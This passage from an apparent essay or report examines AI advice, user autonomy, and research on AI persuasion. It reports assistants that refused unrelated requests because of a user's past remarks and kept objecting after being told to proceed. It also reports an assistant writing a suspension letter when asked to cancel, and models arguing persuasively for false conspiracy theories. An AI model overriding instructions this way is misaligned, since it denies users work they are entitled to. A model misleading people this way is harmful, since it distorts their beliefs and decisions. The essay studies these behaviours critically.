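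This lets us distinguish between women who reject the same advice. A woman who distrusts the assistant because it twice gave her husband the wrong dose is responding to evidence, even if she distrusts it a little more than the evidence warrants. Another woman relies on the assistant for advice about her thyroid tablets, blood pressure and diet, and distrusts it only about the drug she doesn't want to take. If she can't say why it would be less reliable about that drug, her distrust probably comes from her wish to stop taking it. She resembles Tony, who can see that pain is a reason not to slap people but can't see that it is a reason not to slap his victim.

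### Advice about facts and advice about what matters

"You need this drug" can also mean that the drug is worth taking despite the bruising, which is a claim about what should matter to the woman as well as about her risk. The assistant's 90 per cent record on stroke risk doesn't show that it is reliable about what should matter to her, and a record that did would be hard to establish. Researchers can count strokes, but to check whether a drug was worth taking they have to ask patients, and the assistant's advice may already have shaped the answers.

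It doesn't follow that people should never defer about values. David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, says he gets caught up too easily in nationalist feeling when his country goes to war, and regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon reaches the more sober view almost at once. Enoch concludes that he should rely on Alon's moral judgement when the next conflict begins, especially if he has to act on it by voting. This track-record argument about values seems reasonable, but Enoch has checked Alon's judgements against his own calmer ones for years, and few users have done anything similar with an AI assistant.

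Eric Wiland distinguishes deferring about which reasons bear on a question from deferring about how to weigh them. The woman has more to gain from the first kind of deference. The assistant might point out that anticoagulants can interact with other medicines, or that a stroke could leave her dependent on her sister, and she may not have considered either. She can then decide for herself how much they matter.

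An assistant may even have evidence of what she cares about. Perhaps she told it last month that she dreads losing her speech, as her father did after his stroke. Reminding her could be useful, since people misread themselves, as Emily did when she took her unhappiness with chemistry for weakness. But the woman may have changed her mind since, and she is usually better placed than the assistant to know. If she accepts everything the assistant tells her about strokes and rejects only its view that the tablets are worth the trouble, that disagreement alone doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

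### Following advice too little and too much

Researchers who study automation ask whether people's reliance on a system matches what it can do. People under-rely on it if they reject advice they have good reason to accept, and over-rely on it if they accept advice they have good reason to doubt. Early research found signs of both. Yang (2026) notes in *When History Overrides Intent* that some studies found aversion to algorithms after they made errors, while others found algorithm appreciation. Other work found that prompting people to examine AI advice can reduce over-reliance.

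The same person can have both tendencies, so counting how often she follows advice can be misleading. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are correct, and she accepts 90. Although the two rates match, the ten pieces she rejects might all be correct, in which case she has accepted all ten of the assistant's mistakes. To know whether she responds well to the assistant, we have to know which advice she rejects.

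Yang studied a newer problem, in which an assistant remembers earlier conversations and lets its picture of the user override her current request. He first collected 118 public reports from users. In one, an assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly, and it kept bringing this up after the user asked it to get on with the job. People choose what to post, so these reports can't show how common the problem is. Yang then reproduced the conflict in six models using controlled histories. The models generally held on to positions from the earlier conversation, but they differed in whether they acted on them.

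In a third study, Yang tested the effects on 360 participants. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. In another condition, the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. About as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75 per cent sent the suspension letter. Eleven of those who sent it still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

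Those eleven are the clearest cases of over-reliance, because they sent a letter that didn't do what they wanted. Some of the others may have come to prefer suspension, so 75 per cent is not an error rate. The experiment didn't measure whether suspension was the better choice, but it does show that people can follow an assistant without deciding to believe it. If the woman asked for a letter telling her doctor that she was stopping the tablets, and the assistant wrote that she was pausing them until her next appointment, she might send it without noticing the change. Openly rejecting its advice would at least have required her to form a view.

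### Deference without understanding

A person can also respond to an assistant's reliability so well that she stops thinking about anything else. Knutzen counts independence among several distinct ideas called "autonomy". Outer independence is freedom from other people's domination. Independence of mind means forming and keeping one's attitudes through one's own appreciation of the world, rather than just because other people recommend them. John Stuart Mill worried about a lack of this independence of mind when he complained of the "servility of mankind" and of people who accept church dogma without thinking.

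A person can respond to reasons without being independent-minded. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, a woman who always believes what it tells her is responding to a good reason each time. But she doesn't appreciate the considerations that make the drug worth taking, just as Mill's churchgoer doesn't appreciate whatever truth there is in his creed. Knutzen's notion of independence allows for many kinds of dependence, as it should, since nobody could check all of modern medicine for herself. It rules out only extreme deference, such as that of Hill's deferential wife.

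Deference without understanding also has practical drawbacks. A woman who takes an anticoagulant only because the assistant told her to may not realise that she should mention it to her dentist before he pulls a tooth. She can't easily tell when she no longer has a reason to take it, so she risks becoming like the obedient patient who would fail Weimer's test. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, notes that millions of people now use AI systems as companions and guides, and cites emerging research suggesting that this is beginning to affect their cognitive abilities. Lange worries that doctors and other specialists who always defer to AI will lose the skill to check it.

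Dependence on an assistant can also affect a person's outer independence. The company that runs the assistant can change the assistant's advice overnight, and someone who consults it about everything may not notice. Knutzen reports that some philosophers hold that autonomy consists in not being subject to other people's wills. On that view, the user might be less autonomous even if the company never abused its position.

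Other philosophers doubt that governing oneself matters so much. O'Shea lists Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010) among works critical of autonomy and related values. Outsourcing raises an awkward question for responsiveness accounts. Suppose a woman lets an assistant make her decisions about money, health and friendship. It decides better than she would, by her own standards, and she can take the decisions back whenever she likes. If autonomy is valuable because it involves responding to reasons, it isn't obvious what she has lost, since the way she lives now fits her reasons better.

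One answer is that the assistant does most of the responding. Her life may go well, but she deserves little credit for it, just as Randy would deserve little credit for a life that his friends arranged. This explains why outsourcing would be a loss for someone who wants to achieve something. The answer is less persuasive for someone who just wants her savings to last, and few people think less of a man for leaving his pension to a fund manager.

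A better answer is that her arrangement makes sense only while her trust in the assistant responds to evidence. She has to be able to notice if it begins to choose badly, and the less she decides for herself, the worse she may become at noticing. This matters more where mistakes are harder to see. Bad investments will show up on her bank statement, but if the assistant has been choosing the wrong friends for her, the only sign may be a restlessness like Emily's. She would have to take that feeling seriously while the assistant told her that all was well.

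## Can an assistant test autonomy by offering reasons and watching the response?

While the woman with the anticoagulant is deciding how far to trust the assistant, the assistant might also try to judge how autonomous she is. Suppose the company that runs it wants it to help people who govern their own choices, and to take more care with people who don't. If autonomy consists in responding to reasons, offering people reasons and watching how they respond seems like an easy way to tell the two groups apart.

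1. She states her choice. She wants a schedule for stopping her tablets.
2. The assistant offers a counter-reason, which is a consideration against her choice. It tells her that stopping will raise her risk of a stroke.
3. She replies.
4. The assistant infers from her reply whether she is autonomous in making this choice.

A psychiatrist assessing a patient's capacity also offers her considerations and listens to her response, but he has training and a long interview to draw on, while an assistant has a few lines of text. The assistant also needs a rule for judging from a user's response whether she is autonomous. A crude rule would count her as autonomous if she changes her mind and not otherwise. Few people would defend that rule openly, but an assistant would be following something like it if it grew more reluctant to help each time she repeated her request.

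### Readiness to answer

A better rule would consider how she replies rather than whether she gives way. The best philosophical support for this comes from Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*. On Westlund's view, autonomous people hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide their choices. When someone legitimately asks an autonomous person for a justification, she feels that she owes a response, both as a demand she makes on herself and as a pressure from outside. Skill in argument isn't enough, because a very deferential person may be good at examining objections but never expect herself to do it.

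Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, uses two wives to illustrate Westlund's view. A friend asks the first why she has agreed to move for her husband's job even though it will disrupt her own life. She struggles for an answer and finally says that she just wants him to have what he wants. The second wife is a convinced anti-feminist who also thinks that husbands should make the decisions. But she can explain why, perhaps by describing her religious community, and is willing to keep discussing it. Westlund counts the second wife as autonomous but not the first.

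Westlund does not require the answer to be correct, or even to win the argument. She thinks holding oneself answerable involves some humility, because a person has to be open to finding that she can't defend all her commitments. So the woman with the anticoagulant could fully meet this standard by saying, "I know about the strokes, and I'm not sure I can justify this, but I have thought about it." A fluent rebuttal might meet it less well. Westlund discusses a character called Bigsby, who is so confident in the arguments for his self-denigrating values that he can't consider that he might be wrong. She concludes that he is in the grip of those values.

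Knutzen uses a different standard, which is whether a person can track what really matters. Someone could be ready to answer for a choice and still fail to see what is wrong with it. But Knutzen could accept the woman's reply as evidence, since a person who gives a relevant answer to an objection has shown some sensitivity to reasons.

Westlund's view nevertheless gives the test less support than it seems to. She says that how people *would* respond to a challenge matters to their autonomy. Most of us, she says, hold some deep values that nobody has ever questioned, and this doesn't make us less autonomous. According to Lee, Westlund also thinks that a person can show she is answerable by signalling that she will reflect on what she has heard, or by trying to repair or end a relationship that is in question. The assistant would see little of this, and a user who closes the window and lies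 awake thinking about strokes may have taken the counter-reason more seriously than one who writes a long reply.

The assistant may also make its own evidence unreliable. In an earlier paper that Jackson quotes, Westlund describes people who can respond appropriately but aren't inclined to without a material incentive. If the assistant withholds the schedule until the woman explains herself, it gives her such an incentive. Her explanation then shows that she wants the schedule, and perhaps that she is good at explaining things, but not that she holds herself answerable.

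### One reply and many situations

Responsiveness concerns what a person would do across many situations, but the assistant observes only one. Eric would refuse to pay $1,000 for a Super Bowl ticket but would be willing to pay $2,000. He looks sensible to anyone who only sees him turn down the $1,000 ticket. A single reply about strokes is likewise consistent with many patterns of response.

A woman who responds well to reasons might stay put for any of these reasons.

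- She has already weighed the point. Her cardiologist told her about strokes two years ago, and she has thought about it since.
- She distrusts the assistant, perhaps because it once gave her husband the wrong dose.
- She regards her reasons as private.
- She is tired. It is eleven at night, and she wanted a schedule and not a discussion.
- The counter-reason is weak. The assistant has quoted a figure for people over 75, and she is 52.

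A woman who responds badly to reasons might give way.

- She agrees with whoever spoke last, and tomorrow she will agree with her sister.
- The assistant has praised her for being so thoughtful, and she wants to keep its good opinion.
- The assistant's long and vivid description of a stroke has frightened her into saying yes, much as the sight of a needle frightened Miss MB into saying no.

How often assistants flatter or pressure people in these ways is an empirical question, but because it can happen, a test of autonomy shouldn't pass everyone who changes her mind.

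Keeping a choice after hearing a new reason can be a sign that someone has chosen well. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that human reason aims at erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions, whether or not she has actually considered them. Koralus gives the example of a man who has stocked his fridge with care and can therefore eat whatever he finds in it, confident that he would make the same choice after a long inquiry into nutrition. If someone asked him a sensible question about his dinner, he would consider it and then eat the same dinner. A dogmatist would eat the same dinner too, so the assistant cannot tell them apart just by whether they change their minds.

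### What staying put is worth

Bayes' rule, which we used to calculate the woman's confidence in the assistant's advice, can also be used to calculate how much the assistant should learn from her reply. Suppose that 5 per cent of users who make requests like hers cannot respond to reasons about the choice. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those users keep to their choice when the assistant offers its counter-reason, as do 60 per cent of the users who can respond to reasons. These figures are invented, but they are fairly favourable to the test, because they make users who can respond to reasons four times as likely as the others to change their minds.

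Of 1,000 users, 50 can't respond to reasons, and 45 of those don't change their minds. The other 950 can respond to reasons, but 570 of them don't change their minds either. So 615 users don't change their minds, and 45 of them, or about 7 per cent, can't respond to reasons. The assistant initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the woman couldn't respond to reasons, and her refusal to change her mind should raise this to only about 7 per cent. If it treated everyone who didn't change their mind as lacking autonomy, it would be wrong about 570 of the 615.

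The test barely changes the assistant's estimate because people who lack the ability are only one and a half times as likely to keep their original choice as people who have it. To raise the estimated probability that someone lacks the ability from 5 per cent to 50, a reply would have to be 19 times as common among those who lack it. Offering a counter-reason could hardly draw out such a reply, because so many capable people have already made up their minds.

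Changing the assumptions doesn't make the test reliable. If people who lack the ability tend to be compliant, so that only half of them refuse, the woman's refusal should lower the assistant's estimate of the chance that she lacks it to about 4 per cent. If half of all users lacked the ability, as might be true on some hospital wards, the same refusal would raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 60. So the assistant has to know roughly how many of its users can't respond to reasons, and whether those users are mostly stubborn or mostly pliable. A company that offers an assistant to the general public is unlikely to know either.

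### Repeating a reason and changing it

If the assistant asks again, further refusals add less evidence than the first, because they aren't independent. A woman who stays put because she has already weighed the risk, or because her reasons are private, will refuse again for the same reason. Five refusals in a row would raise the estimate from 5 per cent to about 29 only if each were independent evidence.

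Suppose that 513 of the 570 capable users who stayed put have a settled reason of this kind, and the other 57 were wavering. The assistant repeats its point until all the waverers give way, while none of the 45 people who lack the ability do. Even in this best case, only 45 of the 558 remaining users lack the ability, so the assistant's estimate that any one of them lacks it rises only to about 8 per cent. In practice it would do worse, because some people who lack the ability would also give in from weariness, and the assistant would wrongly take this as a sign that they can respond to reasons.

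Varying the strength of the reasons is more informative, because the regular pattern that Fischer and Ravizza look for is visible only when the reasons differ. Suppose the assistant asks the users who did not change their minds what they would do if the drug lowered their yearly risk of a stroke by 20 percentage points instead of 3. Someone who has weighed a benefit of 3 points and rejected it has no settled view about a benefit of 20. Perhaps only 10 per cent of the capable users in this group would still refuse, compared with 80 per cent of those who lack the ability. That leaves 57 capable users and 36 others, so the estimated share who lack the ability rises to about 39 per cent.

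| What the assistant has observed | Users who lack the ability | Users who have it | Chance that such a user lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| She gives way | 5 | 380 | 1.3% |
| She stays put | 45 | 570 | 7.3% |
| She stays put however often it repeats the reason | 45 | 513 | 8.1% |
| She stays put and would still refuse a much larger benefit | 36 | 57 | 39% |

The assistant could also ask about considerations that shouldn't matter, such as whether it makes any difference to the woman that she has already paid for three months of tablets. If she changes her mind over this as readily as over the risk of a stroke, she is probably being agreeable. A question like this can identify compliant users who pass the original test. The assistant should keep the question open, though, because offering her a reason it knows to be worthless would be a kind of deception.

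Even with this improved method, a woman who refuses the larger benefit is still more likely than not to be able to respond to reasons. She may be like the Jehovah's Witness, who refuses blood however much good it would do. Her answers are also only about what she *would* do. Miss MB could have said sincerely that she would accept a needle for her baby's sake, as she did each time she signed the form. So hypothetical questions are a better test of whether a person recognises reasons than of whether she can act on them.

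### Whether she owes the assistant an answer

The woman might also refuse to give reasons. Lee discusses a patient known as Betty, whom the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg met in her work. Betty turned down a skin graft that might have saved her life, and seemed to think it unreasonable for anyone to demand her reasons. Her doctors were highly articulate, and she had long preferred to be alone. Westlund argues that Betty was not governing herself in this decision, because she was in the grip of the value she placed on independence and on opposing authority. Lee thinks this standard is too demanding. As Schellenberg points out, socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to feel threatened by a demand to justify themselves.

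Lee seems right about Betty, at least on the facts given. Her silence fitted the solitary life she had chosen, so it is poor evidence that something went wrong in this decision. Westlund can soften her verdict because she holds that people owe answers only to legitimate challenges. A challenge is legitimate only if it is clear why the critic cares what the person thinks and does, and if she cares in a way she can reasonably expect to matter to that person. The challenge must also suit the context and allow for different kinds of response. A sister who would have to care for the woman if she had a stroke plainly has the standing to make such a challenge, and a neighbour might too.

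It is doubtful that an assistant can take part in a real exchange of reasons. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, in which people who talk in order to understand each other implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and each can challenge the others to back up these claims. Monti argues that chatbots can't take part on these terms, because they have no experience of the world, no place among people who live together and no inner states to be sincere about. They still influence what their users decide, so the influence is not reciprocal. Monti thinks that systems able to point to the sources behind their statements would come closer to meeting these terms but still fall short.

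If Monti is right, the assistant is asking the woman to answer to it when it can't answer to her in return. She could ignore it without failing to hold herself answerable to anyone. But it doesn't follow that she can ignore what it said. Someone who throws away a leaflet containing an excellent argument has still missed the argument, even though a leaflet can't answer to anyone either. Koralus similarly observes that if a question leads a person to change her mind by her own lights, the new view is hers, whether the question occurred to her spontaneously or came from Socrates or an AI system.

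So the woman may have good reason to think about the risk of a stroke, but no obligation to tell the assistant what she thinks. This is a problem for the test because the assistant can observe only what she tells it, not the thinking that bears on her autonomy.

### Giving reasons as a form of paternalism

George Tsai argues in "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) that offering reasons, which people usually regard as the respectful alternative to paternalism, can itself be paternalistic. He is concerned with cases in which someone offers reasons because they distrust another person's ability to recognise or weigh them, and in doing so deprives her of a chance to work things out for herself. A father might send his grown-up daughter an article every morning about the poor prospects of actors. Even if every article is accurate and she is free to delete them all, he is treating her as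 someone who wouldn't have thought of this without him, and he leaves her little room to think about it in her own time.

If the assistant mentioned the risk of a stroke once, in case the woman didn't know, it would not be doing anything like this. Most people would want it to tell them, just as they would want a stranger to tell them that the bridge was damaged. The test uses the same words to find out whether she can take them in. It starts from a doubt about her competence, though she has done nothing to raise that doubt except want something the assistant advises against.

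One could reply to Tsai that friends do this all the time. A friend who says "You do know you could have a stroke?" may be wondering whether the woman has lost her senses, but is asking mainly because the answer is useful to both of them. Tsai's objection is much stronger when the assistant repeats a point she has plainly understood, or picks questions to learn about her rather than to help her. This is a problem for the test, because the questions that reveal most, such as the one about a benefit of 20 points, often do little to help her decide.

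Lee worries that insisting someone is not autonomous, when she protests that she is, implies that her perspective doesn't count and that she doesn't know her own mind. Lee therefore sets a high burden of proof for denying that a person is autonomous, and wants anyone who has doubts to ask the person about her reasons first. Lee's example is a group of women who campaigned against abortion. Many of them described being ambivalent about pregnancy, or even resisting it, before they came to their present view, and some had given up an earlier attachment to liberal feminism. An observer who knew only their conclusions might have assumed that they had absorbed sexist ideas without thinking.

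Conversation is more useful in Lee's case than in the test, because Lee's observer already had doubts and listening to the women helped to remove them. The assistant starts with no particular doubt, so a good answer can lower its estimate of the chance that autonomy is lacking only from 5 per cent to about 1, while a bad answer may create an unnecessary suspicion. Lee accepts that what people say can sometimes be a reason to hesitate about their autonomy, and that an articulate defence can hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing. She therefore recommends asking people for their reasons without accepting Westlund's claim that autonomy consists in readiness to answer.

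### Adviser and judge

In the test, the assistant that recommended the drug also decides whether rejecting its recommendation counts against the woman. In the earlier example, the assistant wrongly told 70 women that they needed the drug. Any of them who doubted this was closer to the truth, but an assistant that takes its own advice for granted would treat her doubt as a failure to respond to a reason. Women who were better at noticing the mistake would therefore do worse on the test.

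Doctors can be in the same position when they assess the capacity of patients who have refused their treatment. But their patients usually know they are being assessed, and they can ask for another doctor or, in the end, go to court. Sudiksha Thirumalesh's parents got a ruling overturned this way. Someone chatting to an assistant may not know that it is assessing her. If the company told her, she could give whatever answers seemed likely to get her the schedule, which would make her replies even weaker evidence. If it didn't, she would have no chance to correct a mistaken verdict.

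### Helping people reason without grading them

An assistant can also offer reasons simply to help someone decide. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose this for medical consent in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*. They start from the idea that people seldom make important decisions alone. Someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, all of which are a kind of scaffolding for her decision. But a patient deciding about surgery may have only one conversation with a doctor, and may not ask questions for fear of wasting the doctor's time.

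Allen and colleagues propose a consent process with four phases. The patient discusses her goals with a doctor, then talks to a clinically validated AI system at home for as long as she likes. The system explains the options and helps her work out what her values imply in this case. It then writes a report for the doctor on her questions, her concerns and anything she may have misunderstood. Finally, the doctor discusses whatever remains unclear with her and confirms her consent. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the system could steer her, for example if the order of its questions suggested how much quality of life is worth giving up for a longer life. They suggest it should present several ways of weighing these values and let her form her own view. They also think more patients might refuse treatment under this system because they would feel less social pressure to agree, which is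 a good reason not to treat refusal as a warning sign.

But the design still involves some grading, because the report would also flag signs that the patient lacks understanding, voluntariness or capacity. A doctor reviews the flags, which is a real safeguard, but if sticking with the same choice were one of the signs, nearly all the flags would be false alarms on the figures used above. Some patients may also talk more freely to a machine because the conversation feels private and anonymous, and the report could undermine that advantage.

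Allen and colleagues suggest a better use for patients' responses, evaluating the system. They would measure whether patients' choices fit their stated values and stay stable, whether patients remember the important facts, whether they feel that the decision was theirs, and whether they can explain it. Judging a single patient by that last measure would be unfair to the farm worker who shrugs and says that he has had enough. Averaged over thousands of patients, it could show that one version of the system explains things better than another, without anyone having to decide whether the farm worker was autonomous. Steering would still be hard to detect, because if patients who used the system chose differently from those who didn't, the system might have pushed them or it might have helped them to understand.

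Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes an adviser that reasons together with its user over a long period. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. Suppose it advises a lapsed vegetarian to decline a meat dish, and she replies that being a vegetarian isn't part of who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser's models are wrong, her values have changed, or she is making excuses for a weakness or misunderstanding herself. Saying that she *never* cared about eating meat suggests an error in the models, while saying that she *no longer* cares suggests a change of values. The hard cases are those in which she says one of these things but is mistaken or insincere.

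Lang calls the method co-reasoning because the adviser has to give reasons too. If it doubts what the person it advises says, it must be able to explain why, and it must give way if she shows that its models are wrong. It can't overrule her. This is much better than a test that never considers whether the assistant is mistaken. But Lang also thinks that the adviser may ask for more justification when a change of values is sudden, large and poorly explained, and may refuse to update its models without it. Suppose the woman with the anticoagulant told the adviser last month that she dreaded losing her speech and now says that this doesn't worry her. She would have to persuade it that she had changed, though not that she was right to change. Lee, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the woman. Lang's arrangement does little harm if the adviser only reminds her of what she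 used to think, but it would do much more if she had to convince the adviser before it would help her.

Lang also warns that people trust machines too much, even about their own minds. If the adviser tells the woman she is making excuses, she may believe it when it isn't true, and then start to act accordingly. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's own integrity is some evidence of weakness of will, but admits that Huckleberry Finn is a problem for this. Huck felt guilty about helping Jim, and a co-reasoning adviser that relied on his guilt would have advised him to follow his official principles.

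Koralus compares a good AI system to a philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that the student has considered the main questions about a subject and isn't just parroting a view or holding it dogmatically. He doesn't try to persuade the student of his own view, and a student who hasn't read his work may be unable to tell what it is. They can end up disagreeing without anything having gone wrong. An assistant like this would ask the woman how she would feel about a stroke and how much the bruises bother her, and wouldn't treat her decision to stop as anyone's failure.

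Asking questions doesn't guarantee respect, though. Koralus imagines a hungry man in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. His delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and a fear of missing out leads him to order something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. "Have you thought about what a stroke would do to your children?" might work on the woman the same way. Koralus's solution is that the system must be seeking the truth and trying to help her reach a view she would keep. This is the right aim, but she can't easily check whether a system has it. He also thinks a person doesn't have to face every question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't consider whether there are better friends at another table, and someone who has decided about her tablets needn't reopen the question whenever an assistant brings it up.

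Koralus would give users of such a system stronger privacy than free speech requires, because people who fear being watched may censor their own thoughts. Reporting to the doctor on the patient's capacity is hard to reconcile with that privacy. A student can try out a foolish idea on her tutor because he is there to help her think, but she would be wise to keep it to herself if he were also taking notes for the examiners.

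## How do people respond to reasons offered by AI systems?

Since 2024, psychologists have run several large experiments on how often people change their minds when an AI system gives them reasons. They usually ask people how confident they are in some opinion, have them discuss it in writing with an AI system, and then ask again. The researchers did not set out to measure autonomy, but their results bear on whether good reasons change people's opinions more than bad ones do, as they should for anyone who responds to reasons.

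### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. People in a comparison group, who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, hardly changed their views. The effect also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and participants became less confident in other conspiracy theories that they had not discussed. Many psychologists have thought that evidence can do little to change such beliefs because they meet psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suggested that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was not compelling enough and did not address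 each person's own reasons.

The AI gave people good reasons, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of its claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false. This doesn't show that the reasons changed people's minds. People might have deferred to the AI because they thought it was impartial, or warmed to it because it seemed to listen patiently.

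Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by removing one element of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4. In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still said the theory was false, but then told stories about other false beliefs or asked people to think about the victims of the events in question.

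Other changes made no detectable difference, although the experiment could easily have missed differences of less than about 6 points.

- When the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.
- When they presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9.
- When they told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, it fell by 11.6.
- When they told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies, it fell by 13.8.

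In a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single message written for each person lowered it by 11.8. A chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4.

The result of the warning is especially relevant to whether people were responding to the AI's reasons. If they were just deferring to its verdict, learning that it was meant to persuade them should have made them discount that verdict. But the warning gave them much less reason to discount a specific fact, such as that the Apollo astronauts' flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

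Experiments on who people think they are talking to also provide evidence against special deference to machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the AI still reduced belief when people thought it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming to be AI, not because of it. These results don't rule out deference to anyone who sounds like an expert.

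### People who hardly moved

Most believers still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, only 16.5 per cent of those who began above the middle of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation. Someone who moved by the average amount, from 80.5 to 69.6 per cent confident, would lower her odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. That would be a reasonable response to evidence that was only 1.8 times as likely if her theory was false as if it was true. For a theory as badly supported as a faked moon landing, this change seems far too small. But she couldn't check the AI's claims during the conversation, so some caution made sense.

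In the versions that allowed evidence, about 45 per cent of the people whose explanations Costello and colleagues analysed had not lowered their confidence at all. They complained, among other things, that the AI gave too little evidence, didn't go deep enough or wasn't objective. People who respond to reasons would make such complaints, but they can also be invented afterwards. Either way, not lowering one's confidence after hearing good evidence was common, so it can't be a reliable sign that someone lacks an ability most adults have.

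Distrust explains some of the resistance. People who trusted AI less shifted their views less, though even those with fairly low trust shifted almost 11 points more than the comparison group. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people told that a chatbot was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Their caution is a response to a reason if the warning is true.

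A general willingness to follow evidence may also matter. Costello and colleagues went back to 623 people from the 2024 research who had answered questions about whether they revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. A person one standard deviation more open-minded than average moved about 3.7 points further. This is what we would expect if the conversations worked by giving people reasons, but the statistical support is weak. People also answered the questions about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led some to describe themselves as more open-minded.

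### When the AI argues for something false

All this research compares evidence with no evidence, or one way of presenting evidence with another. Testing whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones requires giving them bad ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it.

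In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people each discussed a theory with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results in a second experiment. Yet an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. About 26 per cent of the first AI's checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 12 per cent of its claims against them. People still rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the arguments against.

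So an observer can infer very little from a person's change of mind about whether the reasons were good. These people may still be able to respond to reasons. Like Connie, whom the investment company deceived, they had evidence-relative reasons for a false belief and no easy way to check those reasons.

Some of the results suggest that people noticed a difference between the better-supported and worse-supported sides. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. If equal numbers of people heard each side, about 70 per cent of those who moved that far would have heard the better-supported side. A change that large is therefore some evidence that the reasons were good, but nearly a third of such changes would still be mistakes.

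After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. People would behave this way if they responded to evidence, but also if they agreed with whoever spoke last.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI was told to argue for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, and it fell with GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A fear of looking foolish may explain this asymmetry better than a desire for better reasons before speaking in public, because the asymmetry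 was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side.

Telling the AI to use only accurate claims also helped. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points when GPT-4o argued for a theory, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory instead. Belief still fell by 11.0 points when it was told to argue against one. But accurate claims can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations from the first experiment in which the AI's arguments for a theory were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points. An assistant could tell the woman with the anticoagulant that many people with an irregular heartbeat never have a stroke. That is true, but it would mislead her if the assistant didn't mention how much higher her risk is than other people's, and checking each claim wouldn't protect her from that omission.

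### How much the AI says and how accurate it is

In political arguments, AI systems seem to persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. On average, they ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the AI's position than a comparison group that had no conversation. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, ahead of telling personal stories and appealing to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues also found that relevant facts and evidence moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

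The most persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They also told another model to invent evidence, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test of whether people can detect invented evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

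Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In one experiment the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved participants' opinions on British policies by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

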